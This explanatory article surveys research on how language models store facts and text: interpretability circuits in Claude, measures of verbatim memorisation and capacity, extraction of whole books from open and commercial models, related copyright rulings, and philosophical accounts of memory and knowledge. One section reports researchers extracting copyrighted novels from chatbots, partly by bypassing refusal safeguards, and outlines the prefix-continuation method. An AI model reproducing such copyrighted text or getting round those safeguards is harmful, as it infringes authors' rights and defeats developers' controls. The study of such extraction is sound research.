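The graph describes an imitation of Claude, so the researchers tested it by changing feature activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". Claude had therefore stored the capitals in a form it could combine with another fact, and had not just memorised a sentence about Dallas.

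A second circuit affects whether the model tries to answer at all. Researchers tested the model with the name Michael Batkin, which it did not recognise. The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a next-token predictor, since a sport is almost certain to come next. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model replied with an apology that it could find no record of him.

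The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens their activation. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features, which allows the model to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

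This circuit can misfire. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Recognising a name is thus partly separate from recalling a particular fact about the person, and the model can invent an answer when it recognises the name but lacks the fact.

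Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this picture is partial. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. Altering an answer often took changes much larger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a token draws on one earlier word rather than another, which is a large part of recall in the account by Geva and colleagues.

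### Separating facts from general skills

Another approach sorts a model's parameters by how widely the model uses them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split the feed-forward matrices into components and estimated how sharply the loss curves when each component changes, averaged over many texts. This estimate approximates the same Hessian that influence functions use.

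Suppose one component has a curvature of 1 on every text, while another has a curvature of 100 on one text in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.01. A component with a low average may therefore matter a great deal for a few texts and not at all for the rest, as one would expect of a component that stores a memorised passage.

The researchers removed the components with the lowest averages from three late layers, numbers 23 to 25, and tested the model again.

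| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions without it | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Factual recall falls between reasoning and recitation. Editing some of the model's layers reduced accuracy most on rare kinds of fact. Accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. Recall of a fact that appears in many contexts may rely on more widely used components, or the model may hold enough copies of the fact to recall it after losing a few. The edited layers come well after the point where Hochman and colleagues found that processing at the name was usually complete. This suggests that later layers contribute to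 recall too, although the two studies used different models.

The drop in arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model set out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums or a precise method of calculation that few other tasks use, and Merullo and colleagues can't tell which. The edit also raised the average loss on ordinary text from 2.95 to 3.13, so some of the removed components were useful for more than recitation and rare facts.

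## How much of its training text does a model store word for word?

Language models store only a small share of their training text word for word, but some store a few entire books. A model is more likely to store text that appears often in its corpus, and larger models usually store more.

### Three meanings of memorisation

Suppose a corpus contains a page from a newspaper called the *Oldwick Gazette*. The page has a copyright notice that also appears on 10,000 other pages, and a report on the village flower show that appears nowhere else.

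A model has memorised a passage verbatim when its parameters hold enough information to reproduce it word for word. A trained model has probably memorised the copyright notice in this sense. Identical output is not enough to prove memorisation. If a user pasted the flower show report into a prompt and asked the model to repeat it, the model would do so even if it had never been trained on the page.

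*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a stricter test. A text is extractable with k tokens of context if the corpus contains k tokens followed by that text, and the model produces the text by greedy decoding when given only those k tokens. If a corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. The copyright notice would pass. The flower show report would probably fail, because one wrong token is enough.

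Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure how much difference a single document makes:

counterfactual memorisation of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. If models trained on the *Gazette* page get 45 percent of the report's tokens right and models trained without it get 30 percent, the report scores 0.15. The copyright notice scores about zero, because a model trained without this page still learns the notice from the other 10,000. The notice is therefore extractable but not counterfactually memorised, and the reverse is true of the report.

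For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. Among news articles, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28, and two nearly identical notices about share options scored under 0.04. Some very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

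These models had only 112 million parameters and were trained on their text 60 times. A large model trained on most pages only once would probably show lower scores, but few researchers can afford to train the hundreds of large models needed to check. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses the same definition.

### What makes text easier to extract

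Carlini and colleagues looked for extractable training text in GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from the corpus and counted the passage as extractable only if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly.

"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" found that a model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. Models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the corpus, but the success rate rose steadily with the number of copies. It also rose with the length of the prompt, and the largest model completed 33 percent of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450.

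The researchers deliberately picked many repeated passages, so these percentages don't describe the corpus as a whole. They estimate that the largest model has memorised at least 1 percent of the entire Pile. To check that the models weren't just guessing well, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent, compared with 40 percent for the GPT-Neo model of similar size.

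Later work has qualified the findings on model size and prompt length. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that larger models memorise more on average, but not more of every book. A model with 12 billion parameters could reliably reproduce slightly more of the novel *Sandman Slim* than one with 70 billion. Models of similar size from different developers also differed widely on the same book. Longer prompts revealed more memorised text, but the gains shrank as prompts grew, and the models still failed to reproduce many passages even when given 800 tokens of context.

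An exact-match test can also miss a lot because it ignores output that differs from the original by only a word or two, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. These near-copies may matter as much as exact ones for privacy and copyright.

In some settings, extraction may depend almost entirely on repetition. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. Once the dataset was large enough, the models correctly completed passages from it no more often than passages that were not in it, so the remaining successes came from general predictive ability rather than memorization of particular pages.

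### Separating memorisation from generalisation

If a model answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" with the right 31 digits, it may have memorised them or worked them out. Morris and colleagues distinguish unintended memorisation, which is the information a model holds about its particular dataset, from generalisation, which is what it has learned about the process that produced the data. The ability to multiply counts as generalisation, even if the corpus contained this calculation.

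They measure both in bits. A model that gives a text the probability p can be used to compress that text to about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make shorter files. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

unintended memorisation of x = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

When both models are available, the compressor uses whichever predicts the text better. Suppose a sentence in the flower show report takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 140 with the model trained on the *Gazette*. The trained model has memorised 60 bits about the sentence. If the sentence took 210 bits with the trained model, the memorised amount would be zero. It would also be near zero for the 31 digits if the reference model could do the multiplication.

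This method falls short because no reference model captures everything that is general about English. Morris and colleagues avoided the problem by training models on random data. They drew each token at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carries exactly 11 bits, and each sequence had 64 tokens, or 704 bits. No token helps to predict another, so a model can encode the data in fewer than 11 bits per token only by storing the sequences themselves.

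As the researchers increased the number of sequences, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 complete sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was close to 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not hold extra data.

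When trained on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. Their predictions on new text began to improve only when the dataset held more information than they could store. One explanation is that a model that cannot store every passage must rely on patterns that many passages share.

Morris and colleagues also tried to tell from the loss alone whether a passage had been in the training data. In some cases they did this almost perfectly for models from which they could not extract a single passage. A model's parameters can therefore hold information about a text that the model can't reproduce. The researchers predict that this test would do no better than chance on an average passage for most modern models, because such models train on so much text.

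### Why estimates of capacity differ

Allen-Zhu and Li reported in 2024 that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They trained models on facts such as the capital of the USA and counted the information in those facts. The figure held even when they reduced each parameter to 8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports only 0.785 bits per parameter, although it uses the random-data method of Morris and colleagues.

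Models had to store different things in the two studies. Allen-Zhu and Li counted knowledge that a model could use in other tasks, and their work on invented biographies showed that being able to recite a sentence is not enough for this. With random sequences, a model only has to predict the tokens, and every correct prediction counts. Parameters that hold sentence patterns or help the model use a fact presumably add nothing to the 2-bit figure.

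Song and Ye trained their models to memorise a random answer for each of many short inputs written like arithmetic problems, such as two numbers with a division sign. With numbers below 113, each answer contains about 7 bits of information, and the model has to match it to the right input among more than 6,000 very similar ones. A plausible reason for the low figure is that telling the inputs apart takes up parameters but doesn't count as stored information. Their models also differed in design and training settings, so the type of data may explain only part of the gap.

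Measured capacity also depends on the length of training, and stopping early gives a lower figure. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a model with 2.2 million parameters to memorise random sequences and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000.

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
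|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | 3.0 to 3.95, rising with training |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | One random answer per short input | 0.785 |

Tan and colleagues also studied LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Adapters of about the same size stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the feed-forward layers and 2.03 when attached to the attention layers. The difference fits the evidence that feed-forward layers hold many facts, but the sequences were random, so the advantage is not specific to facts or language.

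The type of training made a bigger difference. The researchers hid two-digit secrets in the answers of some training examples. An adapter trained by supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in the secrets, while one trained by reinforcement learning stored none. The second adapter learned only from rewards for its own answers, and it almost never guessed a secret. If large models behave the same way, the text they store word for word comes mainly from the stages that train them to predict text.

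### How much text would fit?

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store

7,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 25.2 billion bits, or about 3.15 gigabytes

The Olmo 3 model of that size was pretrained on 23.7 terabytes of text, about 7,500 times as much as fits in 25.2 billion bits without compression. Text can be compressed, so this ratio exaggerates the shortage of room. If a good model needs 3 bits per token on top of what it knows about language in general, 25.2 billion bits would hold 8.4 billion tokens, or about one in every 700 of the 5.93 trillion in that corpus.

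A model can't store most of its corpus word for word, but a ceiling of 8.4 billion tokens would still hold 84,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each, so it doesn't rule out that a particular novel is stored. The amount of text a real model can recite should be far below this ceiling, because its parameters are also used for grammar, reasoning and everything else. The estimate is also extrapolated a long way, from models trained on random data that had at most about 20 million parameters.

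The same arithmetic suggests that limited capacity is not the only reason models miss rare facts. Li estimates that it takes about 9 bits to specify an institution's founding year between 1500 and 2025. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could in theory store over 1.5 billion such years. It probably misses many of them because they appear too rarely in the corpus or are worded in too few ways.

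### Books in open models

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of each of 200 books was stored in 14 open models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers are known to have trained on. The researchers chose 100 at random and picked the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

They took 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every ten characters. They gave the model the first half of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the second half exactly. They counted the second half as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. This is a demanding threshold because the probabilities of the 50 tokens multiply. Even if each token has a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is only about 0.5 percent. To reach 0.1 percent, a model must give the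 tokens a typical probability of about 0.87.

Two checks support the method. On four books published after the Llama 3.1 models were trained, it found only copyright notices and popular quotations. It also found almost nothing but widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible, in Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books.

By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, the figure was below 2 percent. The model had memorised only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, an average that hides the large differences between books.

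The training data for all three models in the following table included Books3, which contains both novels. The table gives the share of each book covered by passages that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts, and the share for those it would reproduce at least once in two attempts.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 100 | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 100 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 2 |
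|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The most likely reason for the difference between the books is that other websites quote *Harry Potter* far more often. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* fits this explanation. Large models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek had all memorised the same two stretches of the novel, which contain famous lines that many web pages repeat. The models may have learned the lines from those pages without being trained on the book itself.

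Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4 and 6 percent. Repetition of the book's text elsewhere does not explain this gap, so differences in training must matter as well, such as how many copies of a book the developer used and how many times the model was trained on them. Within each size class, newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones.

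A model that has memorised a book in pieces may still be unable to recite it from start to finish. To test this, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first six tokens of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case that is not representative of most books they tested.

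### Books in commercial models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and some also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested whether they could still extract long passages from four commercial models. They used 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States, and ran the tests in August and September 2025. They had to bypass safeguards on some models, while others continued the books when asked.

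They counted only long matching blocks of at least 100 words, in the right order, and divided the total by the length of the book. By this measure they recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share recovered | Longest block in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

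The researchers used different settings for each model, so the results don't rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its 4 percent covers only the text it produced before then. It may have memorised much more.

The results varied between books as much as they had for the open models. The researchers recovered over 94 percent of *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered only 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3, though the book is so long that this is still about 3,700 words. None of the four models adequately continued *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, or a novel published after their training.

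The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised, so a typical book would probably give much lower figures. Much of the models' other output was new writing that reused the books' characters and plots. *Extracting books from production language models* does not count this writing as extraction, although the writing also reflects what the models learned about the books.

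### Do the parameters contain a copy?

Copyright law generally lets authors control copying of their work. If a model's parameters contain a copy of a novel, a company may be liable for distributing the model even if nobody prompts it to recite the novel. Cooper and colleagues set out this argument in American law, and say that authors who sue AI companies often describe models as copying machines, while the companies describe parameters as statistical correlations that contain nobody's expression.

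The argument that a model contains a copy of a work starts with the experiments. The prompt supplied only the first six tokens of *Harry Potter*, so the rest had to come from the model's parameters. The lack of readable sentences in the parameters is a weak objection, since a compressed file has none either. Under American law, a work can also be derivative, and so need permission, if it contains a substantial amount of the original's protected expression, even if it isn't a complete copy.

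However, a compressed file gives back the same text every time, whereas a model needs a suitable prompt and may produce the text only once in a thousand attempts. A court would have to decide how often a model must produce the text to count as storing a copy. The model's parameters also do much more than store the book, and for most books nobody has managed to extract any text. A company can further argue that a stored copy is fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, if the model normally produces new text. Cooper and colleagues find this argument stronger for a model kept on a company's servers than for one the company gives away, because the open model is itself the product.

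Courts have reached different conclusions. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they learned from the whole training set and do not store particular texts. The court held that the parameters contained reproductions of the lyrics, even though they were stored only as numerical values. It also held that the European exception for text and data mining covers copies made to analyse works, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model.

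The High Court in London decided the other way the same month, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its claim about training, but the court still had to decide whether the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" under British law. The judge ruled that it was not, because its parameters did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

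These two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. They applied different laws to different kinds of model, and the German court had lyrics from ChatGPT as evidence of storage. A finding that one image model holds no copies is weak evidence about whether a language model that can reproduce a song's lyrics holds any. Both rulings were first-instance decisions. In 2025 a Hungarian court also asked the EU Court of Justice, whose rulings bind national courts throughout the EU, whether training a chatbot counts as reproduction. The question arose in a dispute between the publisher Like Company and Google.

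In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the best-known American case about training models on books, assumed without deciding that the models held compressed copies of the authors' books, and still found that training on the books was fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave infringing copies to users. The judge ruled against Anthropic over its permanent library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

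Uneven memorisation also creates a problem for lawsuits on behalf of all authors. Members of an American class action must have questions and injuries in common, but a model may hold nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another. Cooper and colleagues found large differences even between books by the same author, so evidence about one book may not apply to another.

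## Does what a model stores count as memory or as knowledge?

A court can find that a model contains a copy of a song without deciding whether the model remembers the song or knows what it is about. Philosophers and psychologists developed their detailed theories of memory and knowledge for people and, to a lesser extent, for other animals. These theories often conflict when applied to language models. Some of the conflicts are about how to define the words, while others depend on facts about models that experiments can check.

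### Events, facts and skills

Psychologists usually distinguish three kinds of memory. Episodic memory holds events from one's own past, such as a particular birthday dinner. Semantic memory holds facts, such as the capital of France, which people can recall without knowing when they learned them. Procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bicycle. A person can lose one kind and keep another. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he didn't remember having tried it before.

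Language models have something like semantic memory, since they can answer factual questions with no source text in the prompt, and something like procedural memory, since they can write grammatical sentences. Stored text and skills are also partly separate in the parameters. Merullo and colleagues removed most of a model's ability to recite passages, and its logical reasoning hardly changed.

Episodic memory is harder to find. A model normally can't describe any of the training steps that shaped it, though some information about timing survives. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's internal states can show whether it learned about a name earlier or later in fine-tuning. But a woman who knows that she learned Spanish before Italian does not necessarily remember a single lesson. Some chatbots refer back to earlier conversations, but usually because software has saved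 notes and adds them to the prompt, which is more like consulting a diary than remembering.

Researchers studying animals have faced the same difficulty. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts and worms. The jays prefer worms, but worms rot. Jays that had learned this searched for worms after four hours and for peanuts after about five days. They had evidently retained what they hid, where, and how long ago. The researchers called this "episodic-like" memory because the behaviour does not show whether a bird relives hiding the worm.

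### Does a model remember a poem?

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out the causal theory of memory in *Remembering* (1966). On their account, a person remembers an event only if they experienced it, can now represent it fairly accurately, and do so because the experience left a trace in them. In one example, a man called Kent sees a car accident and describes it to a friend. A later blow to the head destroys Kent's memory of the accident, and the friend repeats his description to him. Kent can now describe the accident correctly, and his description comes originally from his own experience. He still does not remember the accident, because he got the details from his friend, not from a trace the accident left in him.

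A person can also remember something without realising it. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who paints a farmyard he believes he has imagined. His parents recognise it as a place he saw as a child. Martin and Deutscher conclude that he was remembering it. If they are right, a model's inability to tell remembering from inventing does not rule out that it remembers.

Suppose a user types the first line of Shelley's "Ozymandias" and a model supplies the other 13. Copies of the poem in the corpus changed the parameters during training, and those parameters now produce the words. The prompt doesn't rule out memory on Martin and Deutscher's account, which allows prompting as long as the trace supplies what the prompt leaves out. Cooper and colleagues got a nearly exact copy of a whole novel from a prompt of only six tokens.

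The model therefore meets the causal part of the theory, so whether it remembers the poem depends on whether training counts as an experience. Training doesn't count if an experience has to be conscious and training is not, but it does count if an experience is any input that leaves a trace. Measuring the parameters further won't settle which meaning of "experience" to use.

A correct fact whose source is lost is a different case. A model may have learned from thousands of web pages that Paris is the capital of France, but it can't name any of them. People can't say where they learned most of what they know either. The theory of event memory does not apply to such facts, but a similar condition for them would be that earlier learning left a trace that now produces the answer.

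Models often meet that condition, but a right answer alone does not prove that they have. A model that chooses an Iranian city because the name in the question looks Persian has made a good guess that relies little on memory. A model that copies the answer from a web search is in the same position as Kent after the conversation with his friend.

### Traces that share the same parameters

The causal theory is easiest to apply if each experience leaves its own trace, like a photograph in an album. In *Philosophy and Memory Traces* (1998), John Sutton instead defended the view that the brain stores many memories on top of one another in the same connections. Sarah Robins argued in *Representing the Past* (2016) that this view creates a problem for the causal theory. If no part of the store belongs to a particular event, it is hard to say that the memory came from the trace of that event rather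 than from the traces of a hundred similar ones.

A memory with only two parameters shows what is at stake. It stores each event by multiplying a cue by a value and adding the result to the parameters, which start at zero. Event A has the cue (1, 1) and the value 3, and event B has the cue (1, −1) and the value 1:

parameters = 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2)

Neither number belongs to A or B alone, but both stored values can be recovered exactly. Multiplying the parameters by A's cue, adding the products and dividing by 2 gives A's value, (4 + 2)/2 = 3. The divisor is 2 because the cue multiplied by itself gives 2. The same steps with B's cue give (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

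Adding event C, with the cue (1, 0) and the value 5, changes the parameters to (9, 2). A's cue now returns 5.5 instead of 3, and B's returns 3.5 instead of 1. All three events helped set the parameters, but recall now mixes their values. Sharing parameters is therefore harmless when the cues don't overlap, but Robins's objection becomes serious when they do.

What a language model stores can behave like memory or like knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B produced a copy of *Harry Potter*, which shows that a distributed store can keep the details of one text, and Zhang and colleagues detected the effects of single documents in small models. But for the capital of France, the contributions of thousands of pages have merged, and it may make no sense to ask which page the model is remembering.

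### Reconstruction and invention

In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), Kourken Michaelian argues that remembering doesn't require a trace. On his view, remembering is a way of imagining one's past, and imagining counts as remembering if the system that constructs the scene is reliable. Experiments on human memory give this view some support. People who hear a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "awake" and "tired" often confidently recall hearing "sleep", which was not on the list.

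The view fits language models well in one respect, because a model constructs every answer one token at a time, whether it is reciting a sonnet or making something up. But Michaelian is concerned with a person's own past, and a model's training is at best a doubtful example of one. One can still apply his test to facts by asking whether the process that produced an answer usually gets such answers right.

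The test is useful for invented citations. Suppose a user asks for a paper on a narrow topic, and the model gives a real researcher, a real journal and a plausible title for a paper that does not exist. On the causal theory, the model can't be remembering the paper, because there was never a paper to leave a trace. Only the pieces, such as the researcher's name, left traces. On a view like Michaelian's, the false citation is an error of memory if the model's references on that topic are nearly always real, but a confabulation if most of them are false. In the second case, even a correct reference is correct largely by luck.

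Robins distinguishes misremembering, which distorts information a person has retained, from confabulation, which has little connection to retained information. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper on image recognition, which was a real paper in the right field but by someone else. That error looks more like misremembering, as when people falsely recall "sleep" from a list of related words, than like inventing a paper.

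### Justification and reliability

Many twentieth-century philosophers analysed knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, a woman who has counted five oranges on a table knows that there are five, while someone who guesses five does not. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases in which a person has a justified true belief and still seems to lack knowledge. In a well-known similar example, a man looks at a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind a hill. He has a good reason for his belief, but it is true only by luck.

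Language models can be right by luck in a similar way. If most French publishers have their offices in Paris, a model that has learned nothing about a particular publisher will still often be right when it answers "Paris".

Reliabilists, of whom Alvin Goldman is the best known, hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it. This makes it easier for a machine to have knowledge, since it does not have to defend its answers. Experiments can also measure how reliable the process is.

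How reliable a model is depends on which process we measure. Suppose a model answers 99 percent of questions about capital cities correctly and 25 percent of questions about obscure papers. If the process is "answering questions about capitals", it is reliable, and the model knows that Paris is the capital of France. But if the process is "answering factual questions", and half of those are about capitals and half about papers, it is right only 62 percent of the time. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the process the generality problem. It arises for people too, but it is particularly awkward for language models because the same parameters and the same way of choosing tokens produce both kinds of answer.

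Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, so confidence could help to separate knowledge from memory. An observer could set a high confidence threshold and count only the answers above it as knowledge. Assistant training makes confidence a worse guide to accuracy, so on a reliabilist view a model could lose some knowledge without losing any facts from its parameters.

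### Five definitions and a survey

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model could meet or fail. They count a model as believing a statement if it gives the statement high confidence compared with rival answers. They also asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

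| Definition | A model knows a statement if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | it is true, and the model believes it, everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | it is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
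| Knowledge as basic | it is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | it is true, and the model believes it only because of a motive to be truthful | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | the model probably knows it and the relevant statements that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

In a small test, whether Llama 3 counted as knowing that platypuses are mammals depended on the definition of knowledge. The model's answers were that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the strict true-belief definition, Llama 3 does not know that they are. Fierro and colleagues also asked for a step-by-step explanation. It listed the right features and described platypuses as unusual, so they counted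 the belief as justified. The model also passed the prediction test, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true nearly all the time.

The strict definition is too demanding. Plenty of people would answer the four platypus questions as Llama 3 did, and nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. Under it, someone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would also have to know every theorem. Most experiments on models, however, set too low a standard. Fierro and colleagues point out that researchers usually credit a model with knowing a fact if it completes a single sentence correctly, even though a model may name Berlin as the capital of Germany in one wording and Hamburg in another.

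Among the philosophers, 54 percent said that language models do not know anything at present, and 11 percent said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes. More respondents said that models could know things in theory: 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists. Only 22 percent of the philosophers and 7 percent of the computer scientists said that nothing non-human, including animals, can know things.

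These figures are weak evidence. Only about 38 computer scientists took part, so the gap between 31 and 34 percent is a difference of one person. The survey also left out the requirement that a model believe everything that follows from a statement, so respondents weren't judging the strict definition in the table. The "knowledge bank" is a loose rendering of Timothy Williamson, who argues that knowledge can't be analysed into simpler parts, so the philosophers' rejection of it may tell us little about his view. The answers do show that two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it knows anything.

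### Tacit knowledge

A person can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can know facts in a similar, tacit way. The idea comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 placed tacit knowledge between two cases: a program looking up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database, and a system merely behaving as if it followed a rule. A classifier that tells cats from dogs might be using their ears or their eyes, and its correct answers don't reveal which. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that explains the behaviour, even if nobody can identify that structure just by inspecting the system.

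Davies sets three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a small network that names the city where a tourist attraction stands.

**Semantic description** requires that the inputs and outputs stand for something. A language model meets this condition easily, because an input sentence about the Eiffel Tower and the output "Paris" both stand for something by ordinary convention.

**Causal systematicity** requires that inputs with a common meaning lead to the output through a common mechanism. One mechanism should handle every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, and another should handle those about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that has memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers, but it would fail this condition. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by changing something inside the network. If the Eiffel Tower sentences share a mechanism, altering it should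 change the answers to all of them together and leave the answers about the Brandenburg Gate unchanged.

Syntactic structure requires that inputs with the same meaning also share a property that sends them to the common mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks do not meet this requirement. Their pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from their pattern for it in "a cup of coffee", so a mechanism has no single property to respond to.

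Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. A language model represents words with similar meanings as nearby vectors, and she argues that this is enough for the model to process them similarly.

She could make a stronger reply for some sentences. Attention can't reach later tokens, so a model computes the same vectors for the words "The Eiffel Tower" in any two sentences that begin with them. Davies's original condition holds for those sentences. Her weaker version is needed for sentences such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to", where the earlier words change the vector at the name.

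Budding's evidence for a common mechanism is that the edits by Meng and colleagues usually carried over to other wordings and left other facts mostly unchanged. She calls this evidence preliminary. Edits sometimes fail to spread, and sometimes they affect unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues also found that edits work in layers where causal tracing had not located the fact. Budding suggests that a mechanism may extend over several layers, which fits the later finding by Hochman and colleagues that models have several routes to the same answer.

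Because of the reversal curse, a common mechanism may not cover both directions of a fact. A model could tacitly know that Mara Venn is the mayor of Oldwick without tacitly knowing who the mayor of Oldwick is, which would be a strange thing to say about a person.

Experiments can test how widely the mechanisms are shared, but they can't settle whether to call the result knowledge, an issue Budding deliberately sets aside. Knowing the capital of France ordinarily involves some idea of what a capital is. People can also use a belief for many purposes, whereas the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that tacit knowledge of grammar is used only in speaking or listening.

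### Knowledge through success at a task

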